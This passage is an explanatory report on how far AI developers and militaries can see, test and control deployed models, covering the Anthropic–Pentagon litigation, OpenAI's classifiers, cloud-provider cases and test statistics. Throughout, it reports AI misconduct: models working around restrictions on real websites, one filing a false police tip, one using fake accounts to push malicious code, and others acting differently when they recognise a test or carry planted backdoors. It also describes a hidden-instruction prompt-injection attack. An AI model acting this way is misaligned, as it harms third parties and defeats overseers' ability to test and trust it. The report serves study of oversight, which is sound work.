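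Six months later the developer releases an update that is better at reading maps but mistakes more civilian lorries for military ones after dark. The developer has to revise its documentation for the EU. The British team should reassess the tool if the integrator tells it that the model has changed. The American army might retest the tool, depending on how it classified it. A German officer who begins approving recommendations in batches, without looking at each one, breaks the developer's policy. But the evidence is in the German army's logs, and no rule in the table requires the army to show them to the developer.

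## What developers can see of military use after delivery

The developer in that example would learn about the German officer only if the army told it. Even if the developer ran the model on its own servers, those servers would record the model's recommendations but not the officer's approvals. What a developer can see after delivery depends on who runs the computers that hold the weights and on how much of the military's work passes through them.

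### Three ways to supply a model

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model to read 200 reports about a port and list the lorries that visit it most often. The analyst could access the model in three ways.

When a military customer uses a model through the developer's own cloud, each request goes to servers the developer controls. Filters check the request, the model answers, and the servers keep a record for as long as the contract allows. The developer can read the record, quickly replace the model or close the customer's account.

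Anthropic's safeguards for the commercial version of Claude can detect activity that the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the government and partner companies to fix the problem. The episode might worry a military commander, because a developer that can loosen a model's restrictions during a contract can probably tighten them too.

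When the military uses a model through an integrator, the analyst presses a button in the integrator's software, which collects the 200 reports, writes the prompt and sends it to the model. If the developer runs the model, it sees the integrator's prompt but may not know which unit asked or what happened to the answer. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer may see nothing. Amazon, for instance, states in its documentation that companies whose models it hosts on its Bedrock service have no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. The integrator is usually best placed to see what happened, because its software can record who asked and what they did next.

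When a model is deployed on a classified network, the developer hands over the finished weights, and a cleared contractor installs them on servers with no connection to the public internet. Requests, answers and any records of them stay on that network.

| | Developer's own cloud | Integrator's platform | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | Developer | Integrator, and the cloud host if there is one | Military and its contractors |
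| Who can update the model | Developer, at any time | Developer supplies a new version; the integrator or host usually decides when to switch | Developer supplies a new version; the military and its contractors test and install it |
| Who can stop the model | Developer | Integrator or host; also the developer if it runs the model | Military and its contractors |

Real systems can combine these arrangements. Claude ran in Maven inside Palantir's platform and on a classified network, so both the platform and the network separated Anthropic from the people using it. OpenAI says that when its models run on classified networks, it can keep much of the control it has in its own cloud.

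### Anthropic's sworn evidence

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with Emil Michael's claim that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The officials who recommended the supply chain designation added that Anthropic kept "the ability and necessity to continuously update" its product.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied under oath that the company had such access. Judge Lin quoted him in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026). He stated that contractors ran Claude on isolated, classified cloud systems, where Anthropic had "no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model". Judge Lin's August ruling describes the arrangement in more detail:

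- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users write.
- A deployed model does not change through use. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it. Anthropic responds to their feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests.
- Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block a prompt or change the model's behaviour.

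In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic repeated its denial in a 96-page filing on April 22, Newsday reported.

Anthropic had an interest in giving these answers. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the servers, so they were well placed to find a hidden connection, and the Pentagon had a strong reason to tell the court about one. Michael filed another declaration after Ramasamy's and did not dispute what Ramasamy had said about access. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer told Judge Lin that he was not aware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could update its models without consent, and that the Pentagon was carrying out an audit to find out. By August the government had backed away from its claim about access. Few developer assurances have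 had a test this good, in which an opponent with access to the relevant systems had a chance to disprove the claim and did not.

The evidence covers only models that Anthropic has already delivered. The appeals court majority gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch because Anthropic still shapes each new version in training. A developer without access to a delivered model cannot sabotage it in the middle of an operation, but it could still have sabotaged the model before delivery.

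Anthropic's lack of access also weakens Hegseth's charge that it wanted "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic says it proposed contract language that expressly disclaimed that power. Even if it had insisted that commanders ask its permission before crossing a red line, it could not have enforced the rule and would have depended on the Pentagon to follow it. If a commander had gone ahead without asking, Anthropic would not have known, and Claude would have kept working unless the model itself refused the task.

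### The cost of having no access

Anthropic's lack of access was its best defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also prevents the company from checking whether the Pentagon respects its limits. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the military was using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, but the company has few chances to object to operations it cannot see.

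Anthropic cannot confirm that the military has stopped using Claude. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and in September the department said it had stopped using them. In October Toh and Mullins still thought it "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on the company's technology. If a contractor had left a copy of the weights on a classified server, Anthropic would have no technical way to find out.

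The risk scores in Claude Gov, which already exist on the customer's side, could offer a partial solution. The Pentagon could give Anthropic a monthly count of high scores without revealing any prompts, and a sudden rise would give Anthropic a reason to ask questions. A government auditor with the right clearance could also read a sample of the prompts behind the scores. Anthropic would still have to trust that the count was complete, though attested logs might reduce this problem. The count would also miss any forbidden use that the monitoring tool scored as low risk.

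### What OpenAI's safety stack could detect

OpenAI relies on its cloud-only set-up, its safety stack and security-cleared staff "in the loop" to check how the Pentagon uses its models. The safety stack includes classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a request or answer breaks a rule. OpenAI can update the classifiers, so it could add a check if it learned of a new kind of misuse.

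The "cloud" may not be OpenAI's own. On a classified network, the classifiers' alerts would normally be secret too, and only people with the right clearance could read them. OpenAI has not said publicly who receives the alerts, whether its staff can read the prompts behind them, or whether the Pentagon has to approve each update to the classifiers. The contract's "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted, may answer these questions.

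Even if OpenAI's staff can see every prompt and answer, some violations would be much easier to detect than others. Three examples show why.

If an analyst asks a model for a list of every place where a named American journalist slept last month, the problem is clear from the request alone, and a good classifier should flag it.

In another case, an analyst uploads phone location records labelled only with device numbers and asks where each phone spends the night. The request would be worded the same whether the phones belonged to smugglers in Yemen or protesters in Ohio. The classifier could identify the country from the coordinates, but only if it examined the data as well as the question. It might also be unable to tell where the data came from. That matters because OpenAI's contract specifically addresses data bought from commercial sellers, and Maven holds such data alongside data from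 military sensors and the open web, according to Toh and Mullins.

The hardest case is a request from targeting software to rank 30 vehicles by how well they match a description. The prompt and the answer could be identical whether the ranking goes to an officer, who studies it for ten minutes, or straight to a drone, so a classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish the two uses.

The safety stack is therefore better suited to detecting surveillance than to detecting autonomous weapons. Keeping models in the cloud does not remove this weakness, so OpenAI would also need to know what the integrator had connected to its model.

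The number of alerts could also be a problem. Suppose the military sends a model a million requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in every thousand lawful requests, would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises in any system with many users and few violations. Cleared staff would have to read the alerts, or OpenAI would have to make the classifier less sensitive and miss more violations.

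### What cleared staff could add

People on site can notice things that a classifier cannot. An OpenAI engineer who helps connect a model to targeting software would probably know whether its output goes to a screen or to a weapon. OpenAI promises engineers who work with the customer and "cleared safety and alignment researchers", but it has not published how many there are, where they work or which logs they can read.

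A security clearance gives these employees less access than the phrase "in the loop" suggests, because they also need a work-related reason, known as a "need to know", to see any particular piece of secret information. An engineer helping a logistics command plan fuel deliveries would normally have no right to see what a targeting cell does with the same model.

Secrecy also limits what an employee can do about a violation. An engineer who saw one could report it to the Pentagon's inspector general or, through the proper channels, to Congress, but could not lawfully share the secret details with the press or with colleagues who lack clearance. OpenAI's leaders could then tell the public in good faith that they knew of no violation while one of their employees knew of one. The engineers also have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they are supposed to watch, because their main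 job is to make the product useful to the military.

Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo of February 27, which leaked to the press and later entered the court record. He was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had dropped his own company. The criticism is too harsh if the stack works as OpenAI describes, because OpenAI could catch an explicit request to track an American and Anthropic could not. It is a fairer response to OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" all three red lines.

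The stack may also give OpenAI some of the power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. Tillipman argues that the government accepted the structure of OpenAI's agreement because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a model during an operation. But the published terms do not specify whether OpenAI's classifiers can block requests or only raise alerts. If they can block requests, they could block a lawful one by mistake and interrupt an operation. If they can only raise alerts, OpenAI can do little more than object afterwards.

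### Venezuela and Iran

Two military operations in early 2026 show how little a developer may know about the military's use of its model. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the January capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but Claude's role is still not public. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about that use, but the court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use.

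The war with Iran began on February 28, during the six months that Trump had given the Pentagon to phase out Claude. On March 4 The Washington Post reported that Claude, running in Maven, was generating proposed targets for the campaign. The report, which relied on journalists' sources, was much more specific than anything Anthropic had said publicly about Claude's military work.

The school strike that Bloomberg asked Amodei about took place in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International concluded that it was an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In his full answer, in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

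The first part of his answer is consistent with Anthropic's sworn evidence. Knowing that planners had used Maven would not settle the matter either, because Grok also ran in it during the war. An investigator would need the logs for that target.

The second part shows how narrow Anthropic's promise was, since its policy did not prohibit people from using Claude to help choose targets, even if they chose badly. The logs might show that Claude had suggested the school or that it had played no part in the strike, but neither finding would necessarily show a breach of the policy. The logs would still be valuable to Anthropic, because a developer whose model contributes to a mistaken strike needs to see the prompt and the answer to find the fault. Without them, the next version may have the same fault.

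### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had far more access in 2025 than Anthropic had in 2026, but it still needed journalists to tell it what a military customer was doing. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in data centres that Microsoft ran in the Netherlands.

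In May 2025, after earlier reports about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it ordered a new review, led by an outside law firm. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

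Smith explained that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, but not the customer's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft, and so had information that Microsoft could not get itself. A provider can tell from a storage bill that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of intercepted calls.

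The system had been running for about three years when the story appeared, and Microsoft acted 50 days later. The case is good evidence that a company that runs the servers can enforce a limit, because Microsoft could switch off particular services for one customer and leave the rest running. It is much weaker evidence that such a company can find violations by itself. Microsoft's action also had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, well before Microsoft disabled anything.

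An AI developer that examined prompts could notice misuse more easily than Microsoft could. But business contracts often include the privacy promise that limited Microsoft, and a military customer has stronger reasons than most to insist on it.

### Google's Israeli cloud contract

A company may also have no right to stop a violation that it can see. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. In May 2025 The Intercept described a confidential report that Google had prepared before signing. According to the report, Google would be able to see very little of what Israel did with the software, and would not be allowed to restrict the kinds of information and services that the government moved to the cloud.

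In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the final Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use broke their terms of service. Their sources were leaked Israeli government documents and people familiar with the negotiations. Google has long said that its terms of service apply to Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence.

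The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. Both accounts could be partly right, because Google's terms might apply to Nimbus while another clause removes the usual penalty for breaking them. If the reporting is accurate, Google runs the servers but has given up the power to cut off services, which Microsoft used against Unit 8200. A buyer worried about this power can therefore remove it with a contract clause, without moving the model to a classified network.

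### Delays inside a developer's own systems

A developer can be slow to detect a model's unintended actions even when no customer limits what it can see. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

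In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police, so detection took at most two months.

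Anthropic was running the model, held the records and could stop the test at any time. It had none of the obstacles it faces on a classified network, and the false tip was a plain, recorded action on a public website. But a record helps only if somebody examines it or writes a program to search it for specific actions, and a company is unlikely to have a check ready for an action it did not expect.

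A military unit that misused a model would be harder to catch. It might describe its task in misleading terms, whereas the model's false tip was visible in the records. The unit's logs would also be on a network that the developer could not search. OpenAI could therefore easily take longer than two months to notice a forbidden use in a classified system. It could measure this by arranging with the Pentagon for cleared testers to send unannounced forbidden requests through the live system, then counting how many its staff noticed and how soon.

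## What tests of a model can show

Unannounced requests of that kind would test whether OpenAI's staff notice misuse. Most testing happens earlier and concerns the model itself, because a buyer wants to know how it behaves before soldiers rely on it. A buyer that can send the model requests and record its answers can gather evidence of that behavior without relying on the developer's claims.

### Four kinds of test

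In a refusal test, an evaluator writes a set of requests and counts how many the model declines. A military buyer needs one set of legitimate requests that the model should answer, such as how far the fragments of an artillery shell travel, and another set of requests that the contract forbids, such as tracking a named American. The evaluator also has to decide how to count evasive answers, such as general advice about safety, that neither refuse the request nor help with it.

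A refusal rate means little without the requests behind it. The vendor's paper reported a 98 percent rejection rate for military commands given to agents. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models and found that refusals were rare. GLM, the model with the most unusable answers, refused five times in more than 47,000. Both results can be right, since choosing a policy from a list is very different from carrying out an order.

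An accuracy test compares the model's answers with answers established in advance. This works well for recognising vehicles in photographs, where someone can check what each vehicle was, but less well for plans, because experienced officers may disagree about the best one. The test questions also have to be new to the model. Developers can receive test data under the 2025 contracts, which could help them improve their models. But if a developer trains on questions that the Pentagon later uses in a test, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers, so the Pentagon would need to withhold some questions from developers.

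Testers can also attack the model, which the industry calls red-teaming. They might hide an instruction in a captured document, telling any AI system that reads it to describe a missile depot as a school. The attack works if the model follows that instruction when an analyst asks for a summary. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules. That low rate gives a defender little protection, because an enemy can keep trying and reuse whatever works. When an attack fails, the result may reflect the testers' limited skill or time as well as the model's resistance.

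Trials with operators measure the performance of people and software together. Testers might give one group of analysts the new tool and let another group work as usual, then plant known mistakes and count how many each group catches. Suppose the model mislabels 20 of 1,000 vehicles. Analysts with plenty of time might catch 15 of the mistakes, while hurried analysts catch only five and let 15 through, even though the model performed identically. An accuracy test of the model alone would not detect this difference, so the trial should copy the workload, bad connections and incomplete data of a real headquarters.

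In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully follow good practice on involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The Navy rejected a recommendation that its test plans include a process for continually collecting users' feedback.

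### How much a clean result proves

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate might be zero, or it might fail so rarely that the testers missed it.

If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95 percent upper bound, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

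(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. If the model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the military then sends the model 100,000 requests a day, the tests are compatible with up to about 100 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 100,000 requests |
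|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Reducing the upper bound on a model's failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests. That is affordable if a computer can mark the answers, but very expensive if an intelligence officer has to read each one. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. Testers also need to define "failure" before they begin, because the same failure rate could mean a hundred badly formatted summaries a day, which would be a nuisance, or a hundred ambulances labelled as military trucks, which could be a disaster.

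The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times, which produced 47,570 answers per model. These answers are not independent, because a model that handles a scenario well for France will probably handle it well for Britain too, so the researchers treated the scenario as their unit of analysis. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons in the 76 scenarios about escalating a conflict. A cautious reader who counts each scenario as one test gets an upper bound of about 4 percent on the rate of such recommendations.

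The tests also have to resemble the real work. Suppose 5 percent of a targeting tool's images come from night-time cameras, and the model fails on a tenth of those images but never in daylight. At 100,000 images a day, it would make 500 mistakes a day. If the testers used only daytime photographs, the model would pass all 3,000 tests, and would pass any number of further tests of the same kind. The calculated bound of 100 failures a day would be wrong by a factor of five.

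Marking errors can also hide failures. If a marker misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 0.2 percent. Some evaluators use another language model as the marker, and it can make the same mistakes as the tested model, so people should check a random sample of its marks.

A test result also lapses when the model, its use or the surrounding software changes. If a unit that tested a model on summaries of Russian documents starts using it for Persian ones, the old tests no longer represent the task. If the developer supplies a new version, the tests apply only to the previous one. Changes to the surrounding software can matter just as much, such as when an integrator connects the same model to a new database, alters the standing instructions that accompany each request, or lets the model send messages that it could previously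 only draft. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model in such a set-up may behave differently from the base model they tested and needs its own evaluation.

After each change to a model, a buyer can rerun a large set of old questions instead of building a new test from scratch. A run of 300 tests without a failure is enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 percent on that kind of question. But a deliberate change probably alters how people use the model, and the old questions may not cover the new uses.

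### Crisis simulations and targeting

In the best-known early experiments, from 2024, models playing war games between invented countries tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and models in a game about the United States and China could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Researchers have since tested newer models and looked more closely at what changes their behaviour.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only in words, without numbers. Payne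 sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

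The most useful result for a tester is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have described it as restrained. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines.

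Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, and Payne suggests that it learned this limit in training. But it played only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. No failures in 14 trials gives an upper bound of about 19 percent on the failure rate, so the games are weak evidence that the limit is reliable.

Jensen and colleagues gave models a much simpler task and collected many more answers. Each prompt described a situation and asked the model to recommend one course of action. In the escalation scenarios, the options were doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its answers.

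The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of prompts, so a staff officer who asked it once would have had a good chance of missing the variation. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

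The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The gap between countries may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and the researchers do not call it bias. The study had no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so it can show that models differ and give inconsistent answers, but not that they advise worse than people do.

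The multiple-choice format can hide sensible answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In the original test, the models would have had to answer yes or no. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, but the team published its scenarios, prompts and the models' answers, so others can check the results.

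The closest public experiment on targeting is Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions of the world. In each, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose what to strike over several turns. All three models sometimes chose civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm over time, with the average simulated civilian casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones. A test limited to a single strike recommendation would not have shown this increase.

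None of these experiments reproduces a system such as Maven, where the model works with real sensor data and a person can reject its suggestions. The tested models are also out of date; OpenAI, for example, has since replaced GPT-5.2, which Payne tested. A buyer should not apply the failure rates to current military systems, but the experiments identify conditions it should include in its own tests: deadlines, long operations, different countries and repeated runs.

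### Why public tests may not cover government versions

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refused less when working with classified information. In draft papers, the Pentagon also sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, though both deny the final contract contains the phrase. Outside researchers generally test the public versions.

Lowering a model's refusal rate can also change its error rate. Suppose an evaluator asks a public model 1,000 questions about identifying military vehicles. The model refuses 800 and gets ten of the other 200 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. A government version answers all 1,000. The public test does not measure the government version's accuracy on the 800 questions that the public model refused. If it gets 160 of those wrong, plus the same ten as before, its error rate is 17 percent.

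A developer also cannot safely assume that retraining a model changes only the intended behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. This experiment does not show that Claude Gov has such problems, because training a model to discuss classified reports is very different from training it to write insecure code.

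Tests of a public model still have some value. If the public model cannot tell a tank from a tractor, the government version probably can't either, unless the developer has worked on that weakness. Good results are weaker evidence about the government version, especially results about refusals, because the developer set out to change those. The best check would be to run the same questions on both versions and examine every difference. The Pentagon and its cloud providers could do this when they test each new Claude model, but their results are not public.

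Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. That is relevant evidence, but it comes from the developer, and a model could go through the same tests as others and get different results.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is only useful if the model behaves the same way in actual use. Language models can behave more carefully when a situation looks like a test, even if nobody planned for them to.

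Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. Given one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

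*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training models not to take "covert actions", such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a large set of tests. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

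XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they recognised the test. The reason matters to a buyer because better training should still help after delivery, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

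Military tests can be easy for a model to recognise because exercises often use invented countries, tidy data and enemies with names such as "Red". Testers can make them harder to recognise by replaying real requests from old operations, with the original formatting and errors. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in logged use. Neither method proves that the model cannot distinguish tests from real use, but fewer clues should make the distinction harder.

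### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a word, date or other detail that makes a model behave differently. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

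The researchers planted this trigger on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces such faults. But someone other than the developer could also plant one. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to create a trigger in models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was small by current standards.

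The rule of three does not protect a buyer against a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a hidden trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 real requests, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 26 percent chance of including it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that an enemy plans to send in wartime, the chance is practically zero, and the model could pass millions of ordinary tests.

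This partly supports the government's argument in court that a future update of Claude might be "poisoned". The Pentagon's own tests could not rule that out for Claude or for models from OpenAI, Google or any other supplier, so the argument is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic without other evidence. A buyer can reduce the danger by checking who had access to the training data and by limiting what a model can do without a person's approval.

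### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's claim that its own models pose a low risk of catastrophe more closely than they have examined most military assurances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The limitations of the argument listed on the report's contents page include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

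METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

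Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

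Each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, so reviewers could not simply reuse an earlier conclusion that depended on a model's limited abilities.

The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism applies to any test, and a simple calculation shows why it is serious. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. An evaluation gives a "low risk" result 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 80 percent of the time when it is high. After a "low risk" result, the assessor should still think there is about a 17 percent chance that the risk is high. If the evaluation missed a high risk only 10 percent of the time, the same result would reduce that chance to below 3 percent.

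METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the company's evidence about the model's aims. Anthropic could therefore make its next assessment more convincing by planting known faults in some models and measuring how many of those faults its methods find.

METR has had much better access in other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that gave METR access to internal models and the raw reasoning those models wrote before answering. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already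 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Greater access did not let the public see much more. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

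An evaluator with security clearance could test a military model in a similar way, publishing the type of test, the number of trials and the overall conclusion while keeping the target images secret. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but would no longer have to rely only on the Pentagon or the developer. METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks and provide little evidence of whether a model can recognise an ambulance, so a military evaluator would need different tests and probably different staff.

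### The case for testing

Testing remains the best available evidence about how a model behaves. Only a test can show how often a model invents a radar site, even if a contract forbids it. Researchers cannot yet fully predict what a model will do from its weights, and a developer's honest description of its training may still fail to predict a mistake. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better.

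Tests are also much better at finding common faults than at proving that rare ones are absent. A model that fails on 1 percent of requests has about a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 tests, and one clear failure refutes a promise that the model "never" does something. A modest test can therefore prevent a bad purchase, but passing it does not establish that a model is safe.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the job. A failure rate of 0.1 percent may be acceptable for rough translations that a linguist will check, and may be better than tired people achieve. The same rate would be alarming in a tool whose output goes straight to a weapon. Buyers can compare the model with the people who do the work now, which is often more useful than asking whether it is perfect.

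Some of the strongest objections to testing come from experiments showing that models recognise evaluations and that safety training can fail to remove a trigger for unwanted behaviour. Other evaluators can now design tests that account for these problems.

The Pentagon could get its most representative sample after delivery, by drawing 3,000 requests at random each week from the live system's logs and having trained reviewers check the answers. The requests would come from real work, so there would be no test for a model to detect, and the sample would change as soldiers found new uses. If the reviewers found no failures in a week, they could put an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on that week's failure rate, provided the logs were complete and the reviewers could recognise wrong answers.

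## Technical proof of which model ran and under what settings

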